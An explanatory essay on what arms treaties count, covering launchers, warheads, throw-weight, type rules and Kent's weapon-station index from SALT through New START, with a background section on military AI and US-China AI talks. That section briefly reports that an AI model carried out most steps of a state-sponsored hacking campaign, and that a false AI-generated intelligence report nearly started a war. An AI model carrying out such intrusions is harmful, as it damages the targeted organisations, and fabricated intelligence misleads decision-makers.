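# What to count: units and counting rules in strategic arms treaties and in limits on military AI

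## Background: the treaties, the weapons and the kinds of military AI

Strategic arms control is the effort by rival states to agree on limits to the nuclear weapons they could use to strike each other's homelands. From 1972 to 2026 the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, did this mostly by setting ceilings on objects such as missile silos or warheads and writing rules for counting how many each side had. The rules mattered as much as the ceilings because both governments wanted totals they could check, and a satellite can photograph a silo but not the warheads inside the missile.

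Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI), and some experts and officials want to limit that too. A numerical limit would need something to count, such as drones, trained AI programs, the computing used to make them, or the systems in service. Judging whether any of these could serve as a unit of count, as silos and warheads did, requires some knowledge of both the arms treaties and military AI.

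### The weapons

A ballistic missile is a rocket that burns for a few minutes and then lets its payload coast, mostly through space, to the target. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is launched from land and can travel more than 5,500 kilometres. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) is fired from a submarine, usually underwater. The launcher is the equipment that holds and fires the missile, such as a silo in the ground, a tube in a submarine's hull or a large truck. Missiles and launchers are separate objects, so a silo may be empty and a missile may be in storage. Under New START, the last of the treaties, a missile was "deployed" only when it was in or on its launcher.

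The warhead is the part that explodes. It falls back through the atmosphere at several kilometres a second and would burn up without a casing, and that casing is the reentry vehicle. Each one holds a single warhead, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* points out, so anyone who counts the reentry vehicles on a missile has counted its warheads. (The association is a Washington group that promotes arms control and keeps reference pages on the treaties.)

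Early missiles carried one warhead. In 1970 the United States began to deploy missiles with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs. After the main rocket motors burn out, a small steerable stage releases one reentry vehicle towards the first target, then adjusts course and releases the next towards a different target, until it is empty. The American Minuteman III carried three warheads. The big Soviet missile that NATO called the SS-18 carried ten, all in a single silo.

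A heavy bomber here means an aircraft that a treaty lists or defines as able to deliver nuclear weapons at intercontinental range, such as the American B-52 or the Russian Tu-95. Bombers are awkward to count because neither side normally keeps nuclear weapons on board, so an inspector would usually find none.

Diplomats use the phrase "national technical means" for the satellites and other remote sensors that a state itself operates to check that a treaty partner is complying. The sensors include radars and antennas that pick up the radio signals a missile sends during a test flight. Their great advantage is that they work from outside the other country's territory. They are good at detecting silos, submarines in port and bombers on a runway, but poor at detecting what is under a missile's nose cone. To check that, New START let each side send inspectors to the other's territory up to 18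 times a year.

### The treaties

The two powers signed six agreements that matter here. SALT stands for Strategic Arms Limitation Talks and START for Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty.

| Agreement | Signed | What it counted | Main ceiling for each side | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972 | Missile silos and submarine launch tubes | United States: 1,054 silos, up to 710 tubes. Soviet Union: 1,618 silos, up to 950 tubes | Took effect in 1972 |
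| SALT II | 1979 | Missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, of which 1,320 with MIRVs or long-range cruise missiles | Never ratified |
| START I | 1991 | Missiles with their launchers, heavy bombers, and warheads | 1,600 missiles and bombers; 6,000 warheads | In force 1994–2009 |
| START II | 1993 | Warheads | 3,000–3,500 | Never in force |
| Moscow Treaty | 2002 | Warheads | 1,700–2,200 | In force 2003–2011 |
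| New START | 2010 | Deployed warheads; deployed missiles and bombers; all launchers and bombers | 1,550; 700; 800 | In force 2011–2026 |

The third column changes considerably over forty years. SALT I froze only launchers. It did not limit bombers or warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, so both sides could keep adding MIRVs to their permitted missiles. In the same month of 1972, they also signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which capped defensive interceptors at 200 per side and later at 100.

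SALT II extended the limits to bombers. President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Vienna on 18 June 1979. Six months later Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the treaty. Each government then said it would keep to the unratified treaty as long as the other did. The arrangement ended in May 1986, when President Ronald Reagan, who had accused Moscow of breaking its commitment, said the United States would no longer plan its forces by the SALT limits (Atomic Archive, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*).

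START I also capped warheads, but it assigned a set number to each type of missile instead of counting the warheads inside each one. START II would have made deeper cuts and banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. Russia abandoned it in 2002, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). The Moscow Treaty of that year, which American sources usually call SORT, capped warheads but had much weaker verification.

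New START returned to detailed verification. Its ceiling of 800 launchers and bombers included empty launchers and bombers out of service, to limit "breakout", a rapid increase beyond a limit using capacity that the limit did not count. The Arms Control Association calculates that New START's limit of 1,550 warheads is 74 per cent below START I's 6,000, but the two treaties counted warheads by different rules, so the figures are less comparable than the percentage suggests.

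### How New START ended

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. On 21 February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it was suspending the treaty but said it would stay within the numerical limits. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe those limits for one more year after the treaty expired. President Donald Trump called this a "good idea", but Woolf (2026), in *Four options for arms control after New START*, saw no sign that the two governments discussed it further. Putin had not offered to resume the data exchanges, so Washington would have had no means of checking that Russia was keeping its promise. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and no legally binding limit on American or Russian nuclear forces has replaced it.

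China is a large part of the reason. The Trump administration regards a treaty without China as obsolete. China says its arsenal is far too small for three-way talks to be fair. But that arsenal is growing quickly. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute puts it at more than 600 warheads in 2026, up from 100 to 200 in 2006.

Most recently, on 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, and issued a short declaration. It promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but contained no concrete measures. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there was no basis for expecting negotiations soon. *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026), from the Spanish public broadcaster RTVE, also reports his condition that any future framework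 must cover everything that affects strategic stability, including new military technologies. If Russia keeps that condition, the next nuclear negotiators may have to deal with some of the technology described below.

### The kinds of military AI

"Military AI" is a loose term. In a 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, it covers intelligence analysis, targeting recommendations, command and control, autonomous manoeuvre and ordinary office work. The four kinds described below show this range.

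One kind of military AI is target recognition on a drone. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot in the last stretch of the flight. The company Auterion makes a small onboard computer, Skynode, whose software tracks the target in the camera image and steers the drone to it without the link. In 2025 the Pentagon contracted for 33,000 of these guidance kits for Ukraine. The drone is the platform, a general term for a physical vehicle, aircraft, vessel or munition that carries sensors, software or weapons. The AI is added to the platform, and a drone with the kit can look much like one without it.

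Military staff use decision-support software at headquarters. The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video and other reports on one map, marks what look like military targets and helps staff choose weapons for them. American forces use it, and NATO bought a version in 2025. A person still makes the decision but bases it on what the software presents, which can lead to serious mistakes. The War on the Rocks article mentions a false AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran.

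Cyber operations need no platform other than a server, which can be rented. In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI system Claude, reported that a hacking group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations around the world. Claude carried out most of the steps with little human direction, and a few of the break-ins succeeded.

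Armed forces also use general-purpose models, much as everyone else does. In December 2025 the US Defense Department opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial AI systems, beginning with a version of Google's Gemini. Staff can use the same system to summarise an intelligence file and to rewrite a leave policy, and civilians use closely related models for tasks such as homework.

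All of these run on models. A model is a trained AI program, stored as a file of numbers called weights, which determine the program's output for any input. Training sets the weights. A computer runs the model on a great many examples or tasks and, after each batch, adjusts the weights so that the results improve a little.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips at full speed for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. The training compute is then 10¹⁵ × 10,000 × 8.64 million, or about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

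Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs. It happens every time someone asks a chatbot a question or a drone's computer processes a camera frame. Producing a single output takes a tiny fraction of the computing that training did, and often far less hardware.

### What governments have agreed about AI

No treaty sets a numerical limit on military AI. The closest the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have come is to hold talks and agree on a few statements of principle. In 2024 they agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this rule covers who makes the decision and does not define anything to count.

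The talks became more regular in September 2026, when the two governments held their first dialogue on AI under the current arrangement as part of trade negotiations in the United States. China's commerce ministry announced the dialogue (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led it, so economic officials handle the subject, not defence ministries.

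Later that month Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to establish a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House named the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese foreign ministry called it the China-US AI Dialogue. "Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred term for AI and does not refer to a more advanced class of system.

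These steps are modest and have no verification or enforcement. The War on the Rocks article classes them as confidence-building measures, like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, and not as arms control. Even the word "incident" has no public definition. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes an investor who asked whether it would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

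On 10 November Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that officials had held technical-level talks and had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen during the APEC summit. After the trip Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made using AI. So far the only basis for this is his account; VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the summit contains it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored.

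The November session of the dialogue was separate from the leaders' meeting. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("US-China AI dialogue gets under way"), a Taiwanese newspaper report, said that both sides had confirmed the session for 27 November. Three days before then, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?") still described it as due that month. English- and Chinese-language coverage up to early December contains no clear report that the session took place, was postponed or was cancelled. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command.

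## What a unit of account is, and what makes one usable

A unit of account is the thing a numerical limit counts, such as one launcher or one warhead. Choosing the unit is a separate decision from choosing the number. In the early 1980s, a Soviet silo with an SS-18 inside was one launcher holding one missile, with up to ten warheads and a payload of about 7.6 tonnes. A treaty could have limited launchers, missiles, warheads or payload. Two governments that agreed only on "1,000" would have settled very little, because 1,000 such silos could hold 10,000 warheads, ten times as many as a limit of 1,000 warheads would allow.

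To apply a numerical ceiling, the parties need counting rules, which determine when an object counts toward it and as how many units. An empty silo, for example, counted toward New START's ceiling of 800 but not toward its ceiling of 700, which covered only deployed weapons.

An attribution rule is a counting rule that gives an object a fixed number whatever it carries. If the rule assigns ten warheads to the SS-18, each SS-18 counts as ten even when it carries six. A type rule treats every object of a type as having the capability shown by any one of them, so one test flight with several reentry vehicles can make hundreds of missiles count as multiple-warhead missiles. The type rule often supplies the number that the attribution rule uses. *Key Issues for the Strategic Offensive Force Reduction Portion* (Warner, Kent and DeValk, 1985) counted every American Poseidon C-3 submarine missile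 as 14 warheads because that was the most the United States had tested on one.

Verification is how each side checks the other's count, and it can stay much the same while the counting rules change. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensively the parties check compliance, using features such as the number of checking mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access. START I scored highest at 58.7, and New START was second at 56.8. The scores depend on weights the team chose, but the two treaties scored similarly despite having different rules for counting warheads.

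### Six tests

Some units work much better than others, and six tests help explain why. The tests combine ideas from several sources, mainly two scholarly works. In one, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe study how easily an outsider can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one, and how deeply the technology is embedded in civilian life. In the other, Andrew Coe and Vaynman study what happens when the access needed to check a limit reveals too much.

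| Test | A nuclear example that passes | One that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The unit is discrete | A silo | A missile's payload in kilograms |
| The other side can see it | A silo, from a satellite | The explosive yield of a warhead |
| It keeps its identity over time | A silo, which stays where it is | A "new" missile, which may be an improved old one |
| Adding one is slow and costly | A plant that makes bomb material | A warhead added to a missile with room for it |
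| It tracks military effect | A reentry vehicle | A launcher, once missiles carried MIRVs |
| One side's unit is comparable with the other's | A warhead, roughly | A missile with MIRVs |

Discrete units matter because they prevent arguments over fractions. Two governments may disagree about whether a hole in the ground is a silo, but not about what fraction of a silo it is. Payload has no such natural unit, and published figures for the same missile can differ. Glenn Kent, an American general who became an analyst at the research organisation RAND, worked on these measures for decades. His memoir, which RAND published in 2008, reproduces a table that lists the SS-18's payload as 8,000 kilograms. The 1985 study, by Kent and the same two colleagues, lists it as 7,600. Across the 308 SS-18s in the table, the difference is about 123 tonnes, the combined payload of 123 Minuteman IIIs.

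A unit of account is hard to use when officials can't tell a new weapon from a modified old one. An interagency group described this problem in a September 1983 paper, which President Reagan's national security adviser, William Clark, forwarded in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*. Some in Congress wanted each side to retire old weapons whenever it deployed new ones. The group replied that it had "obvious and serious" problems telling a new Soviet missile from a modernised existing one. A rule that counted new missiles would have led to a dispute over every Soviet upgrade.

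Speed matters because a limit is only useful if the other side has time to react to a breach. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) contrasts limits on making fissile material, the explosive ingredient of a bomb, with limits on turning it into weapons. The plants that make fissile material are large and few, and they work slowly. Turning the material into weapons is a smaller job, which a state can do quickly at many military bases and pass off as testing of conventional explosives.

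Comparability caused trouble inside the American government as well as with Moscow. In the mid-1970s Henry Kissinger asked whether Washington could let the Soviets have more launch vehicles in total in return for an American lead in vehicles with MIRVs. This trade assumed that one missile with MIRVs was worth about as much as another. According to a Defense Department history, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger dismissed Kissinger's idea. A lead in MIRVs meant little to him if the missiles lacked accuracy and payload, and he called the Navy's own Poseidon "not a very good weapon".

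No nuclear unit passes all six tests. The silo does very well on the first four but badly on the last two, because its military value lies in what it contains. Yield tracks military effect well, but satellites cannot observe it. Most of the history of strategic arms control can be read as attempts to find a unit that could be counted and was reasonably close to what mattered militarily.

### Seeing enough without seeing too much

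If satellites cannot see the unit, the obvious remedy is to send inspectors. Coe and Vaynman explain why governments so often refuse. Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. A deal saves both sides the cost of an arms race or a war, and the potential cheat will keep to it only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, τ is the chance that monitoring catches an effort that has not yet succeeded, and k is the cost of the effort. G is the gain from succeeding rather than being caught and punished, S is the value the deal saves and makes available as a reward, and δ is the weight the states give to the next period relative to this one. The bracket on the left is the chance that cheating comes to light, either because it succeeds and everyone sees the new weapon or because the monitor catches it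 while it is still under way.

An invented example shows how much speed matters. It ignores the cost k and sets G at four times S. If the chance of success is one in ten per period, the monitor needs to catch at least one in three unfinished efforts. If that chance doubles and everything else stays the same, the monitor needs to catch at least three in four.

That gives a minimum for τ. There is also a maximum, because inspectors who come to count missiles may also learn where a base is weak. Beyond some level of openness, the watching state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. If the watching state's own satellites and spies already provide the minimum, the parties don't need inspectors. Otherwise, a deal is possible only when the minimum is below the maximum. A large, slow-to-build object makes a good unit because it lowers the minimum and lets the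 other side reach that minimum without inspectors.

Coe and Vaynman's cases fit this fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections because a battleship took years to build in an open yard. They failed to limit aircraft and armies, which would have required inspectors. Britain opposed inspection partly because it would have revealed how far British stocks of war material had run down. In the 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it could not give Soviet inspectors the same access. Part of the solution was a sensor at one missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

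Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the success of SALT I after a proposed missile freeze failed in 1964. Soviet military missiles had also become easier to distinguish from space rockets. In the early 1960s, both used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in hardened silos and the space rockets were still on open pads, so a photograph was usually enough to tell them apart.

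*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) recounts Vaynman and Volpe's contrast between missile silos and biotechnology. Few civilian structures look like a silo. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may hold trade secrets unrelated to weapons. So the inspector needs to look closely, and the owner has a good reason to refuse. Daley places the large computing clusters that train AI somewhere between the two.

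A usable unit does not produce an agreement by itself. Wan and colleagues found that political conditions explained the outliers in their scores better than the danger of the weapons did. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader, can make a deal possible. The tests show which limits governments could operate if they wanted an agreement.

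### Units closer to destructive power

Analysts knew early on that launchers were a crude measure, and several proposed counting destructive power more directly. At a Harvard seminar in the early 1960s, Kent proposed measuring a force by ny^(2/3), where n is the number of weapons and y is the yield of each. With yield in megatons, the result is called equivalent megatonnage. The exponent is 2/3 because the radius of destruction grows with the cube root of the yield, and the area grows with the square of the radius. One warhead of one megaton scores 1. Eight warheads of an eighth of a megaton each have the same total yield but score 8 × 0.25, or 2, because they can cover twice the area.

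Kent thought a cap on this quantity would make war less likely. If each side were allowed 800 units of destructive power, it could build 100 large missiles with eight units each or 800 small ones with one each. A government worried about a surprise attack would choose the small ones, since the enemy would then have to spread its own 800 units over 800 targets instead of 100. A cap on the number of missiles instead encourages each side to build larger ones.

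Kent's colleagues objected that no one could verify the yield of a Soviet warhead without extremely intrusive inspections. Kent answered that no one needed to, because a missile's size limits how much it can deliver, and satellites could measure its length and width well enough to calculate its volume as a cylinder, πr²h. The sceptics replied that volume does not exactly determine destructive power. Kent thought this was a strange reason to reject the idea when most of the alternatives ignored size altogether. The sceptics' objection grew stronger with time, though. Against a hardened target, accuracy matters more than yield. Kent's fuller formula divides by the square of the typical miss distance, so halving that distance quadruples the result without changing the missile's volume.

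Throw-weight came closer to adoption. The Congressional Research Service (1982) defined it as the useful payload potential of a missile's booster, and described a Reagan administration plan to cut missile warheads first and equalise throw-weight in a second phase. The reason, according to the 1983 paper that Clark forwarded, is that if both sides have the same number of warheads, the side with more throw-weight can make its warheads larger or add more of them in a breakout.

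By Warner and colleagues' figures, Soviet missiles could lift about 5.4 million kilograms and American ones 1.9 million. They judged that an equal ceiling on throw-weight was unlikely to be negotiable, because it would have required very large Soviet cuts while in many cases leaving the United States room to grow. By the summer of 1983, American negotiators had already told the Soviets that they did not insist on a reduction to the American level. START I later capped throw-weight, but as a secondary limit beside the one on warheads.

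The most ambitious alternative came out of the "build-down" debate of 1983. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, a group of senators originally wanted each country to eliminate two warheads for each new one it deployed, though Kent remembered the trade as two missiles or bombers for one. Kent told Senator Sam Nunn that the plan had two flaws. A country that never modernised would not have to cut anything, and one that did could replace its old missiles with larger ones.

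Nunn asked for something better, and Kent, Warner and DeValk designed an index of "standard weapon stations". Each missile counted as the most reentry vehicles tested on its type or its throw-weight divided by a constant, whichever was larger. The constant was 400 kilograms for missiles with MIRVs and 500 for those with a single warhead. An SS-18 had ten reentry vehicles but counted as 19, because its throw-weight was 7,600 kilograms. The much lighter Poseidon C-3 counted as 14, the most reentry vehicles tested on it. The index counted bombers by take-off weight, at a higher rate for those carrying cruise missiles.

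The index made a compromise easier to imagine. In Kent's figures for mid-1983, the Soviet lead in missiles was 2.9 to 1 by throw-weight but only 1.5 to 1 by weapon stations. Adding active bombers, in which the United States was ahead, reduced the Soviet lead to 1.2 to 1.

Kent recalled that Reagan endorsed this "double build-down" in the White House Rose Garden. In the text of the 4 October announcement (Reagan Library 1983), Reagan proposed a build-down of missile warheads and a parallel one for bombers, and spoke of trading limits on the destructive capability of missiles for limits on bombers, but the announcement does not mention the index. The Soviet delegation soon walked out over the deployment of American missiles in Europe. Two years later Warner and colleagues conceded that many people in Washington had found the calculation too complex, and Kent knew of no agreement that used it.

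### The unit as a convention

Comparing the same two forces can give very different results depending on which of these units is used. Suppose one country has 100 silos with Minuteman III missiles and another has 100 silos with the older, single-warhead Minuteman II. The totals follow from Kent's figures for each missile.

| Unit | 100 Minuteman III | 100 Minuteman II | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
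| Warheads | 300 | 100 | 3.0 |
| Throw-weight (tonnes) | 100 | 70 | 1.4 |
| Weapon stations | 300 | 140 | 2.1 |

Depending on the row, the forces are equal, one is three times the other, or the ratio is somewhere in between. All of the rows are correct. Which one should decide whether the two countries are level depends on what they fear most, not on physics alone, so they have to negotiate it, much as they negotiate other numbers in arms control. In 1963, as Daley points out, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year for a nuclear test ban and Washington asked for seven, and neither figure was based on seismology.

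Because the unit is a convention, it can be useful even when it is inaccurate, and governments have knowingly accepted this. The 1983 White House paper proposed to count missile warheads by the type rule, which treats every missile of a type as carrying the highest number of warheads tested on that type. This gave each side about 8,800 warheads, although the United States had deployed only 7,300 and the Soviet Union 7,900. Both would then cut about 440 a year until they reached 5,000. Officials expected the complaint that the United States would be promising to scrap 1,500 warheads that did not exist. They kept the rule because the other side could verify it, the Soviets already knew it from earlier talks, and it gave both countries the same starting point.

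They could also tolerate the error because the real number of warheads could not exceed the counted number as long as neither side loaded a missile beyond what it had tested. A counted total of 5,000 would have meant 5,000 or fewer. A count of launchers gives no such upper limit on the warheads inside them.

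## Launchers as the unit: SALT I and SALT II

The first two strategic arms agreements counted launchers, largely because each government could count them from outside the other's territory. Lowenthal (1982), in *The START Proposal*, a study of verification for the US Congress, attributed the choice in SALT I partly to the limits of American monitoring. Governments could count submarine tubes as well as silos by satellite, because the tubes' hatches, along the top of the hull, are visible in port.

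Missiles are harder to count than launchers. Analysts can watch raw materials arrive at a missile factory and workers change shifts, but Lowenthal pointed out that they cannot identify the product unless they see it leave or have someone inside. Warheads are harder still. In a closed hearing in November 1977, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance named the number of reentry vehicles as a verification problem. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed the hearing in *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978).

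A government report in the same volume divides monitoring into three tasks: counting objects such as launchers and bombers, measuring quantities such as throw-weight, and watching for banned activities. A limit on launchers relies mainly on counting. The report also argues that monitoring could deter cheating without being certain to catch it. American analysts described a slightly less than 50 per cent chance of detection as "low confidence", but a Soviet official planning to cheat would probably see the same odds as a high risk.

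### The freeze of 1972

The SALT I Interim Agreement was meant to freeze American and Soviet strategic forces for five years while negotiations continued. In the text, reproduced in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021), the two sides promised not to start building more fixed land-based launchers after 1 July 1972, though they could finish those under construction. The agreement gives no number for these launchers. The commonly cited figures of 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet silos cover those that existed or were being built at the time, and the Soviet figure was an American estimate.

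A separate Protocol set numerical ceilings for submarines. The United States could have up to 710 launch tubes on 44 modern submarines, and the Soviet Union up to 950 tubes on 62. (The Defense Department history gives the American limit as 744 tubes, but the figure in the Protocol is 710.) Each tube above a base of 656 for the United States and 740 for the Soviet Union had to replace an older launcher. The owner had to begin dismantling the old launcher when the new submarine started its sea trials.

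The freeze had some effect on Soviet plans as Washington understood them. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), American briefing notes from the month of signature, reported that Soviet yards were building eight or nine missile submarines a year. At that rate the Soviet Union could have had 80 to 85 modern boats with more than 1,000 missiles within five years. The United States had no comparable building programme, so it gave up little by accepting the freeze.

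A count of silos would have meant less if each side could enlarge them, because a larger silo can hold a larger missile. The parties therefore agreed not to increase silo dimensions "significantly", and the chief negotiators recorded that this meant no more than 10 to 15 per cent. This still left some room for argument, because a silo that becomes 15 per cent wider and 15 per cent deeper gains about 52 per cent in volume (1.15³ ≈ 1.52). SALT II later capped the increase in volume at 32 per cent, almost exactly the increase from widening a silo by 15 per cent without deepening it (1.15² ≈ 1.32).

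SALT I also barred the conversion of launchers for light missiles into launchers for modern heavy ones, but the Soviet delegation refused to accept a common definition of a heavy missile. The American delegation announced unilaterally that it would treat as heavy any missile "significantly greater" in volume than the largest existing light one. The Soviet Union then replaced many of its SS-11s, which were light missiles without MIRVs, with the considerably larger SS-19. SALT II defined a missile as heavy if its launch-weight or throw-weight exceeded that of the heaviest light missile either side had deployed by 1979, which was the SS-19.

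### More warheads in the same number of launchers

The freeze worked well as a limit on launchers. The Federation of American Scientists (1979) reproduces the figures that the two governments agreed on for SALT II. By those figures, the American total of silos and submarine tubes in November 1978 was the same as in 1972, and the Soviet total was within ten of its 1972 level.

| | Silos and tubes, 1972 | Silos and tubes, November 1978 | Of these, counted as holding missiles with MIRVs |
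|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,710 | 1,710 | 1,046 |
| Soviet Union | 2,358 | 2,348 | 704 |

The Soviet force had changed as the replacement rule allowed, with 220 fewer land-based launchers and 210 more submarine launch tubes.

The number of warheads changed far more. If each missile could strike only one target, each side would have as many separately aimed warheads as launchers, or 1,710 for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union. In 1972 the Soviet force was still close to its figure because it had no MIRVs in service, while the United States had MIRVs and had already exceeded its own.

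The agreed data and Lowenthal's figures for what each missile carried allow a rough estimate of the number of missile warheads at the end of the decade. The United States had 550 Minuteman IIIs with three warheads each, for a total of 1,650, and 496 Poseidons with an average of nine or ten each, for a total of 4,464 to 4,960. Counting its other 664 missiles as one warhead each brings the total to about 7,000, four times the number of launchers. The same sources give an upper limit of about 7,500 for the Soviet Union, assuming that all 308 SS-18s had MIRVs and that every missile with MIRVs in June 1979 carried the most warheads tested on its type. The actual number was probably lower, but the White House paper described earlier put the Soviet total at 7,900 by 1983, against 7,300 for the United States. These totals leave out bomb loads, and SALT I did not count the bombers either. In 1978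 the United States had 574 heavy bombers and the Soviet Union had 156.

Critics thought the two governments had limited the wrong thing. The press essay *Reflections: The SALT Process* describes a land-based launcher as "a hole in the ground" that could hurt someone who fell into it, whereas warheads kill people. General Edward Rowny, who represented the American Joint Chiefs of Staff at the SALT II talks and later led the American delegation at START, made much the same point in the oral history *Edward L. Rowny*, comparing SALT II to limiting "rifle tubes but not the bullets".

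A launcher count leaves out the number of warheads on each missile, which mattered most in calculations about a surprise attack. Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) quotes an American assessment from the late 1970s that the Soviet Union would soon be able, in theory, to destroy about 90 per cent of American land-based missiles by firing as few as 210 of its own 1,400. With ten warheads each, 210 missiles carry 2,100 warheads, about two for each of the 1,054 American silos. With one warhead each, the same attack would take about 2,100 missiles, more than the entire Soviet land-based force.

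Even then, people disagreed about how much this vulnerability mattered. Podvig notes that American submarines and bombers could independently destroy more than 70 per cent of Soviet economic value, whatever happened to the silos. Vance told the senators that he did not "put much stock" in a Soviet attack on the silos, because Soviet leaders could hardly expect to escape retaliation. But he conceded that SALT II might not stop the Soviet Union from eventually being able to damage the silos very heavily.

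### The type rule

SALT II kept the launcher as its unit but put launchers for missiles with MIRVs into a separate, smaller category. The parties needed a way to tell which launchers belonged there. These could not be identified by satellite, because the Soviet SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 had all flown both with MIRVs and with a single warhead.

The negotiators used flight tests instead. A missile has to release its reentry vehicles in flight to prove the system works, and radars outside the country can observe this. According to Lowenthal, Defense Secretary Harold Brown testified that a new weapon needed 20 to 30 tests before its owner could rely on it, and that the United States could monitor enough of those tests to get the data it needed. So although a country could easily load a missile with MIRVs into a silo in secret, it would have had difficulty developing one without being detected.

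The text that the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979) reproduces turns a test into a count in the following way:

1. If a party flight-tests a missile with two or more independently targetable reentry vehicles, every missile of that type counts as having MIRVs, even if the party has also tested the type with one.
2. If a launcher contains or fires such a missile, it counts as a launcher for missiles with MIRVs.
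3. Every other launcher of the same type then counts too, apart from those used only for testing and training.

The result was one type rule for the missile and another for the launcher. Both were necessary, because with only the missile rule, a government could have said that a particular silo held an older missile without MIRVs, and the other side could not have checked. Lowenthal gives the shorthand as "once MIRVed, all MIRVed".

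The United States had long pressed for this approach, and the Soviet Union accepted it in stages. Soviet leaders had already told Henry Kissinger they were willing to treat any missile tested with MIRVs as having them. The Soviet delegation in Geneva did not accept the American position on launchers until the autumn of 1976, as Iklé reported to Kissinger in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*. It still made an exception for two missile fields.

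The rule counted some launchers as more dangerous than they were. Lowenthal's figures for 1982 include 58 SS-18s with one warhead, but SALT II would have counted all their silos as launchers for missiles with MIRVs. The Soviet Union could have avoided this only by using a visibly different type of launcher for a missile it had never tested with MIRVs. Like the error in the warhead count proposed in 1983, this one made the total too high.

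Each side could learn from the other's tests only if it could observe them properly. The parties agreed not to encrypt telemetry, the radio signals a missile sends during a test, when doing so would impede verification, but each side decided for itself what to encrypt. Americans frequently accused the Soviet Union of breaking this rule, but US officials denied that the encryption had impeded verification. The parties could argue such cases in the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body set up after SALT I, which negotiated over complaints but did not rule on them.

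SALT II banned one Soviet intercontinental missile, the SS-16, because the negotiators could not find a workable counting rule for it. The SS-16 appeared to share several components with the SS-20, a shorter-range missile that the treaty did not limit. According to the Aerospace Corporation's *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2021), American officials feared they would have great difficulty telling deployments of the two apart. The Soviet Union agreed not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16. It also agreed not to make the missile's third stage, its reentry vehicle or the device that aimed the reentry vehicle, since those parts would have helped turn an SS-20 into an SS-16.

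### Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

The two exceptions of 1976 were missile fields near Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, in Soviet Ukraine. Together they had 180 launchers, all of a type that American analysts associated with the SS-19. But intelligence showed that some held SS-19s and others older SS-11s, and Iklé wrote that there was "no hard evidence on the mix". The Soviet delegation said more than half contained missiles without MIRVs.

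Under the American version of the rule, all 180 launchers counted, whatever the mix of missiles in them, because they were of one type and some held a missile tested with MIRVs. The Soviet side thought this counted MIRVed missiles it did not have. If its account of the mix was right, at least 91 of the launchers held SS-11s. Counting those would take up room under the limit for 91 SS-19s elsewhere, which could carry up to 546 warheads in total.

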